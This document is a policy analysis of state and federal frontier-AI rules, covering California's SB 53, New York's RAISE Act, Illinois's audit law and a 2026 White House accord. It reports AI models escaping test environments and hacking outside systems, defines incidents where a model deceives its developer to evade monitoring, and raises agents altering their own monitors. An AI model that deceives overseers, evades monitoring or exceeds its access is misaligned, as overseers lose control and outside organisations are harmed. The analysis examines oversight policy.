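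Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must still publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with $300 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold and conceals a critical incident would break the law but face no fine under it. The penalty clauses in the New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

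The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns against defining the frontier so broadly that relatively benign models face unnecessary rules. Defining it too narrowly may matter more over time, since developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. A practical difficulty is that the state does not know how much computation a developer used. The Department of Technology must consider in its yearly review whether people outside the company could check who is covered.

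### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects. They include:

- how it decides that a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- what protections it then applies
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it secures the weights of unreleased models
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
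- how it manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or a minimum test. A developer could arguably meet the requirement to describe its approach by writing that it rarely uses outside assessors.

The document has force because the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a biological-weapons test before staff make extensive use of a new model, but managers skip the test after a competitor announces a launch. Before 2026 the company would have broken a voluntary promise and perhaps suffered bad press. Under SB 53, failing to comply with its own framework is a violation, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. The state has to prove only that the company did not do what it promised in the framework, not that the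 model was dangerous or that anyone came to harm. If the company also told the public that it had followed its framework, that statement can be another violation, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

The case depends on how the developer worded its promise. A court can enforce "we will run this test before release" much more easily than "we aim to conduct appropriate testing". The developer can also change the promise without anyone's consent, though it must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could drop the test on 1 June and tell the public on 1 July, and the statute does not specify which version binds it in between.

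This is close to the problem Coglianese and Lazer modelled: if a law holds companies to the plans they volunteer, it rewards them for planning less. SB 53 reduces the problem by requiring developers to cover all ten subjects and publicly explain any weakening of their plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this is not enough. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. That version required reasonable protections and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, so a company could have broken the law while following its own framework.

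A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer's report covers basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers already tend to publish a system card describing a new model's tests, and this can serve as the report. The transparency report is less detailed than the EU's model report, but it is public.

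Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which preserves evidence for a later lawsuit.

### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of these events:

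- someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

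"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

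These definitions leave out events a government would probably want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. The EU code gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers would also fall outside California's definition, unless it caused injury or catastrophic damage, or deceived its own developer in the way the law describes.

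It is also unclear how much harm must result from a catastrophic risk before a developer has to report it. If a model helped someone carry out a chemical attack that could have killed hundreds but injured three, a cautious developer would report it, but another might argue that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm passes the threshold.

The provision on deception is the most useful for early warning because it applies even when no one has been injured. It also relies most heavily on the developer, which has to notice the deception in its own systems and judge whether it shows a materially higher risk.

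The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The Office must review what developers send and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but SB 53 does not let it order a developer to fix anything.

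The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and omits company names. This secrecy may encourage candour, and it keeps details of a weakness away from attackers. It also means a company is unlikely to lose customers over an incident, so deterrence depends more on the fine.

### Disclosure of internal deployment

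Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party. While only its own staff use the model, it does not have to publish a transparency report. During that period, the state relies on the developer's framework and on a confidential summary. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

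Suppose a company's staff begin using a model on 10 January. The company assesses the risk that month, sends the summary to the Office at the end of March, and puts the model on sale in June. Officials learn of the risk eleven weeks after staff began using the model, and the public learns of it after five months.

The statute also leaves open what the summary has to contain. Officials would get more from it if it answered questions that a customer would seldom need to ask:

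- Which unreleased models do staff use, and how much more capable are they than the models on sale?
- Can an AI agent change the code that trains its successor, or the system that monitors it?
- How much of the agents' activity does someone or something check, and how quickly?
- How often have models got around a restriction, and what did the company change afterwards?

A one-page summary concluding that the risk is low might meet the wording of SB 53 without answering any of these questions, and the law gives the Office no right to demand the assessment itself. Unless its framework commits it to more, a developer can also carry out few assessments and so have little to summarise.

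Some of this information should stay confidential, because attackers could use it to find weak controls or competitors could learn what the company is working on. Publishing the date of the latest internal assessment, or the fact that the company uses a model much more capable than its public ones, seems less dangerous.

Timing will matter more if developers hand over more of their research to AI. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address. The report uses the term for the point at which AI fully automates AI research, which could bring very rapid gains in capability. A developer could reach that point with unreleased models, and a quarterly summary might then arrive after several rounds of improvement.

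### Whistleblowers and the price of a breach

California has no auditor to check whether a developer keeps its promises, so it depends heavily on the company's own safety staff to report problems. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop these employees from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also may not retaliate against them for doing so.

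If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors who are not accused in them.

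SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on the billing team who notices that someone has switched off a monitoring system has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that has just passed the revenue threshold. For one with $20 billion in revenue it is 0.005 percent, whereas the EU's maximum would be 3 percent. The law does not explain how to count violations, and a court might treat a promise broken at four releases as four violations. Even then, the $4 million total would be far below the $20 million that the developer in the earlier example saved by skipping tests.

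A public lawsuit over a broken safety promise may deter developers more than the fine, because it could worry customers, investors and staff and give other plaintiffs useful evidence. But this requires someone to find the breach and the Attorney General to decide to sue.

### What New York and Illinois changed

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits |
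| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Normal deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
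| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with a version of California's text, so the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks never took effect.

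The final text of New York's RAISE Act kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's signing memo, in which the 72 hours ran from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. The final text also starts the period when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Otherwise, a company could let its lawyers deliberate for two weeks and count the 72 hours from the end of that process. If a developer learns the facts on 1 March, its report is due in New York on 4 March and in California on 16 March, or later if the company could argue that it had not yet "discovered" the incident.

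New York's office also has more powers than California's. It can adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements, which might include a standard list of contents for the internal-use summaries. A developer needs the office's agreement to send those summaries less often than every three months. Large developers pay the office's running costs, so it does not depend on the state budget for every new expert, but it still has to recruit them.

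A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of these costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mostly covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the developer does not have to pass a safety test. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar requirement, but developers there must renew the statement every year, compared with every two years in New York.

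The larger change in Illinois is that, from 2028, a large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the law's framework and transparency duties. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes.

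The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Failing to have the audit done is itself a violation.

Unlike California, Illinois therefore has an outsider who routinely reads the records behind the company's account. If a framework promises a test before each release, the auditor can ask for the dates and logs of every test. The audit has a narrow purpose, however. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that it confirms compliance with companies' own standards. An auditor could therefore approve a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework.

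The developer also chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it the next year. Illinois does not license auditors. It is also unclear how much of the report officials can see. The act lets them request a copy with the developer's redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to have some unredacted copies, but the act does not require developers to provide them.

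### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but most of the official evidence is still to come. The first summary of critical incidents, the first figures on whistleblower reports and the first review of the definitions are all due around 1 January 2027. The Carnegie report of November 2026 is the most thorough assessment so far. According to the report, risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have become documented concerns. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

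SB 53 made disclosure compulsory for large developers. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Outsiders can now compare large developers' frameworks and the summaries they issue with new models, though developers still have considerable choice about what to write. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the decisions California faces early in implementation, along with which companies to cover and how to sort information about incidents.

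SB 53 itself contributes to this vagueness. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship, and found only partial or vague alignment, partly because the legislature did not write SB 53 to satisfy those principles. The analysis is more convincing when it questions whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk, since a developer can publish a complete framework and follow it faithfully even if the framework permits too much risk.

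SB 53 gives government bodies few ways to check what companies say about risk, although the Carnegie report describes the "trust but verify" approach as empowering them to do so. Officials can see whether a framework exists and covers the ten subjects, and whether a transparency report came out on time. They can also compare a company's incident reports with what its staff tell the Attorney General. They cannot tell from those documents whether a test happened as described, whether the company missed an incident, or how much computation it used. To find out, the Attorney General would need a whistleblower, general powers of investigation or a lawsuit. SB 53 has nothing comparable to the European Commission's power to evaluate a model.

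The Carnegie paper recommends that California build on SB 53 by strengthening the system of outside evaluators and assessors, ensuring the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for recursive self-improvement. That information would be hard to get under the law's present definition of an incident, which leaves out many serious security failures. A wider definition would bring in more reports of minor events, and the Office would need staff who could tell these from serious incidents.

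After working on the Carnegie report, some of its contributors joined organisations that the law concerns. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its authors, is now at Anthropic; Michael Chen, another author, is at the Office of Emergency Services; and Dean Ball, who sat on its advisory group, is at OpenAI. These moves are no reason to dismiss the report, but they show that companies, regulators and supposedly independent reviewers all have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

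John Bailey views the state laws more favourably in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The institute generally favours free markets, so his support suggests that disclosure can appeal to people who would resist licensing. Carnegie's report agrees on the starting point but puts more weight on building the capacity to verify. Its case is stronger after a year in which models broke into outside systems, because published promises are of limited use if nobody can check whether developers keep them.

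### Who backed the bills and who fought them

A California Legislature analysis lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sources of SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined a comparable federal or European arrangement. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the signing as the end of a years-long lobbying battle and adds that the law immediately became a leading target in Washington.

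Industry won more in New York. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that a proposed audit requirement was dropped after months of negotiations that companies heavily influenced. When Illinois revived the requirement, the technology lobby fought it hard, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that OpenAI has endorsed the three-state model as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

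Two leading developers may have supported the laws because they already had safety frameworks, so the laws required little new work from them and obliged less careful rivals to write their own. A common template is also easier for them to follow than fifty different laws. A critic could reasonably conclude that the laws demand little of the main companies they regulate, since those companies endorse them. The Illinois audit requirement is some evidence against this, because it adds a real burden and neither company joined the campaign to stop it.

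### The dispute over preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Londono (2026) argues for it in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He says a federal AI law could help consumers and industry, but only if it unifies the rules and preempts state ones. In his view, the country's experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

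The three frontier laws are largely consistent so far. They use the same thresholds and almost the same definitions, and a developer could publish one framework for all three. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) called the differences between the California and New York laws "minor but meaningful" and thought their convergence more important. After one serious incident, a developer would have to notify two agencies, a financial regulator's new office and an attorney general. Reporting to all of them within 72 hours would meet the normal deadline in every state. These notifications are a nuisance, but not a heavy burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

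The objection is stronger as a prediction. CSIS lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and the Michigan bill's sponsor is a Republican, so the movement is not confined to Democratic states. If each new state added its own audit rules or its own definition of an incident, costs would grow. In reply to the broader complaint, the Consumer Federation of America points out that very few of the 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025 became law. That is a good answer to people who count bills as though they were laws, but a weaker one for frontier developers, because a handful of conflicting statutes would be enough to cause them trouble.

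Congress has tried more than once to block state AI laws. In 2025, the House included a ten-year moratorium in H.R. 1, a large tax and spending bill. It would have prevented states, cities and counties from enforcing their AI laws (Frazier and Thierer, 2025, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt later failed. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that promised a federal framework.

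The White House published that framework in March 2026. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the framework called for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would preempt state rules, and that the administration cited the RAISE Act as an example of "woke" law. But an executive order or a policy framework cannot cancel a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. One bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would preempt state laws on model development for three years.

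The states have answered partly by pointing out that there is no federal law to defer to. According to the Daily Herald, Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said when he signed SB 315 that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation, but that many of them were "captive to special interests". The states have also kept their laws similar. Before Hochul signed New York's law, MultiState (2025) predicted that aligning it with California's would help to rebut the charge that state laws form a patchwork. Her amendment aligned the two, but to do so New York gave up the part of its bill that went furthest beyond disclosure.

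The laws also allow for a federal system. California and New York can designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer that follows it then meets the state's reporting duty, though New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if the rule includes equivalent independent audits. Under these clauses, a federal standard that was no weaker could replace much of the state paperwork without a dispute over preemption. California and Illinois have also barred their cities and counties from regulating frontier developers separately. They therefore accept the argument for a single rule, but object to giving up their own rules before Congress has written a replacement.

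States can also reduce duplication by sharing the reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. The RAISE Act lets New York's office pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, so a state without its own frontier AI law could still learn of an incident that affected its residents.

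California legislators opened their new session in December with bills that would go further, covering recursive self-improvement and independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Some of the proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI development could conflict with the draft Great American AI Act if Congress passed it as written.

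## The White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The federal government has so far relied on a pledge instead of a statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which promises four layers of controls and audits for frontier models. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general.

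Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. The sixth signatory was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose main business is the chips that AI companies use. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the EU's code of practice, did not sign the accord. The document is two pages long, one of them for signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

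### The four layers

Most of the wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company makes the same four promises:

| Layer | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they do what the developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run and how much risk to accept |
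| Internal team | To empower a team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems | The team's budget, and whether it can delay a release |
| Outside assessment | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Whom to hire, how often, and what to show them |
| Board oversight | To give an independent committee of directors the reports of the internal teams and the auditors, and the job of ensuring that the company fixes problems | Whether anyone beyond the board sees the reports |

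Mascellino links the promise about hacking to disclosures by three of the signatories over the summer. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar escapes. The pledge is broader on this point than California's law, which usually leaves out break-ins that injure nobody.

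The second layer depends on whether managers listen to the internal team. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme would require a compliance head whom managers overruled to tell the regulator, whereas the accord sends the matter to the board committee. This gives safety staff a useful way around the chief executive, but it works only if the directors are willing to confront him, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect them.

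### What the pledge leaves open

The commitment does not name any auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out, and it does not define "independent". Illinois's law restricts financial ties between auditor and developer, but under the commitment a signatory could call an auditor independent even if the auditor earned most of its income from that signatory.

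The accord also sets no standard for the audit. The auditor assesses whether controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer sets its monitoring system to check one agent session in a hundred. The developer passes if the auditor confirms that the system does this, even if a competent reviewer would have wanted half of the sessions checked. Illinois's audit has a similar weakness, but its auditor works from a published framework that must cover subjects listed in law. The accord does not require a company to publish its controls, so outsiders cannot see what the auditor measured the company against.

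The auditor's report goes to the board committee. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the aim is to give customers and the American people confidence that the technology works as its makers intend, but customers never see the report and so cannot draw much confidence from it. None of the four layers includes reporting incidents to a government agency. If an OpenAI agent escaped again, OpenAI's directors would receive a report, but outsiders would learn of the escape only if the company, the victim or a journalist disclosed it.

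Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the signatories and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The pledge adds no fine to *L* in the compliance condition *p* × *L* > *S*, so a company that weighs only money complies only if other expected losses exceed its savings from breaking the pledge. The developer in the earlier example, with $20 million to save and $30 million in contracts to lose, keeps its promise only if it thinks the chance of customers finding out is above two in three. That chance is probably much lower when the audit report is confidential.

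Other laws may give the pledge some force. If a signatory repeats its promises in the safety framework that California requires, the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised audits it never had might face action by the Federal Trade Commission. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball observes, not the Commission.

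### Why it is closer to self-regulation

Under the accord, companies write the rules, run the controls and choose the people who check them, and no outside body can punish a breach. Basu writes that it "formalizes industry self-regulation". Outside auditors do not change this, because companies can hire and dismiss them with no public duty involved. The accord would also fall outside the European Union's 2003 definition of co-regulation, since no legislative act entrusts anything to the companies.

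The president's signature adds some pressure to comply that a purely private code lacks. The accord is close to what the Australian Law Reform Commission calls quasi-regulation, a code backed by government pressure but not by law. A company that ignored its promises would embarrass a president who can affect its contracts, exports and mergers. But this pressure depends on the president's mood and on how well the company gets on with him. A regulator with a legal duty to act is more predictable for both companies and the public.

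Ayres and Braithwaite would accept self-regulation as a first stage if it came with a credible threat of stricter rules. The accord contains a hint of such a threat, since its signatories agree that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the text does not specify how long the government will wait, or what would count as failure. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, so a signatory had little reason to think that broken promises would lead to a statute while he was in office.

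The participants did not agree on what they had signed. Amodei told reporters that the commitment was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used much the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### From the June order to the accord

The accord followed months of argument over how early the government should see new models. A draft executive order in May 2026 would have asked developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Morrison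 Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the withdrawal to concern that the draft could harm American competitiveness.

On 2 June he signed a shorter version, Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for testing how good models are at hacking, from which the director of the National Security Agency would decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework with three parts:

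- A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered.
- It can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, so that hospitals, banks and utilities, for example, can find and repair weaknesses in their software early.

The order adds that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It is also narrow, because the designation depends on a model's cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

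In July the administration was negotiating voluntary release standards with developers. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and determine who could use new models in the United States and abroad. Officials went through the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in early August but would not publish it, so developers who had not seen it could not tell whether it favoured their competitors. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy and that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who got a head start.

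The summer also showed that developers can be under pressure to comply with a "voluntary" process. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an informal process without published criteria or defined timelines, in which developers probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying. In the two months after the June order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. About 100 organisations had early access to models, and nobody outside the process knew how the government had chosen them.

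De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release. She wants it to state the criteria for which models are covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal and what the public will learn. She argues that if the review runs past its deadline, the developer should be free to release the model unless the government can name a legal power to stop it. Officials object that details would help attackers. She answers that export rules long had published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. This is persuasive for thresholds and deadlines but less so for individual test results, since attackers could learn which model to steal from a published finding that it is restricted for its hacking ability.

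The June order lets officials examine a model shortly before release. The September accord covers how a company manages its models throughout training and use, but gives officials nothing to examine. It came after the Hugging Face hack and other incidents. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no limit on the pace of frontier development, although several of the developers that signed it had previously called for a slower one.

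### The Clayton task force and other follow-up

Five days after the signing, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among its members the Federal Trade Commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson; the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael; and the head of the government's personnel office, Scott Kupor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, a wider group than the accord's signatories.

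The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", which is the topic closest to the gaps in the accord.

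The task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This partly makes up for the lack of a reporting provision in the accord. But no statute backs the demand, and developers can reasonably ask what counts as an incident and how soon they must report one. Both points are covered, though imperfectly, in the EU's code and the state laws. Still, a director of national intelligence has other ways to put pressure on a company, and a developer that hid an escape from him would be taking a risk.

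Most of the documented follow-up has come from the government. The accord sets no deadline for companies to hire an auditor or form a board committee, and it does not require them to announce that they have done so. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, but they set no timetable and did not promise to publish the results. The public would therefore have little means of telling whether a company had complied in full by October or done nothing.

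Americans for Responsible Innovation tried to use the task force's 120 days to get more information from developers. In late October it published a proposal that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The accord gives outsiders little information about this form of internal deployment. Its controls "during training and deployment" may well cover a model that writes its successor's code, but only the board would learn how well they worked.

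### What earlier pledges achieved

Five of the six companies, all but xAI, had made promises to the White House before. In July 2023, under President Biden, seven developers agreed to eight voluntary commitments. They promised to test models inside and outside the company before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated content, publish their models' limitations, research social risks, and use AI to help address society's greatest challenges. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

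In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero.

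A zero may mean that a company had weak security, or that it had good security and did not disclose it, and there are sound reasons not to describe one's defences in public. So the scores measure disclosure better than they measure conduct. They also cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge, since OpenAI might have published most of the same material anyway. Still, two years after the promises, an informed outsider could confirm only about half of them. The 2026 accord improves on this by bringing in an auditor who can examine unpublished evidence. But it does not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, so researchers who tried to repeat the exercise could have even less to score.

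The chemical industry offers a longer test with better data. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept its principles and codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. Like the accord, the programme was meant to rebuild public trust after accidents, and it lacked explicit penalties for members that did not comply.

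King and Lenox (2000) examined the programme's effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Federal law already required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox had figures for companies inside and outside the programme from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, and tested whether members improved faster than non-members.

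Members improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions were falling across the industry, so a member that published only its own figures could have presented the programme as a success. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. The study was observational, and companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that signing a code is enough to change behaviour.

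The accord could work better than Responsible Care because six companies can monitor each other more easily than a whole trade association can, and because Responsible Care did not require outside audits in those years. But the chemical study was possible only because a statute required factories to report their emissions in a common form. Frontier developers have no equivalent requirement, so if the accord worked no better than Responsible Care, this might not become clear until a serious accident.

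### The case for voluntary terms, and the replies

Trump defended self-policing partly by saying that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Developers do understand their models best, but the accord itself calls for outside auditors, and if an auditor chosen by the company can examine the models, so can one chosen by a public agency. Trump added that when people use the models for harm, "we are going to nab them". His June order likewise directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Criminal law is much less suited to a test agent that breaks out on its own than to a human hacker with a stolen password, because prosecutors would have to find a person who meant the breakout to happen. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach is testing whether an agent's autonomy is a defence in civil law.

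Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was elusive. His point about obsolescence counts against a statute that lists particular tests, but has less force against a law like California's, which lets each developer choose its tests.

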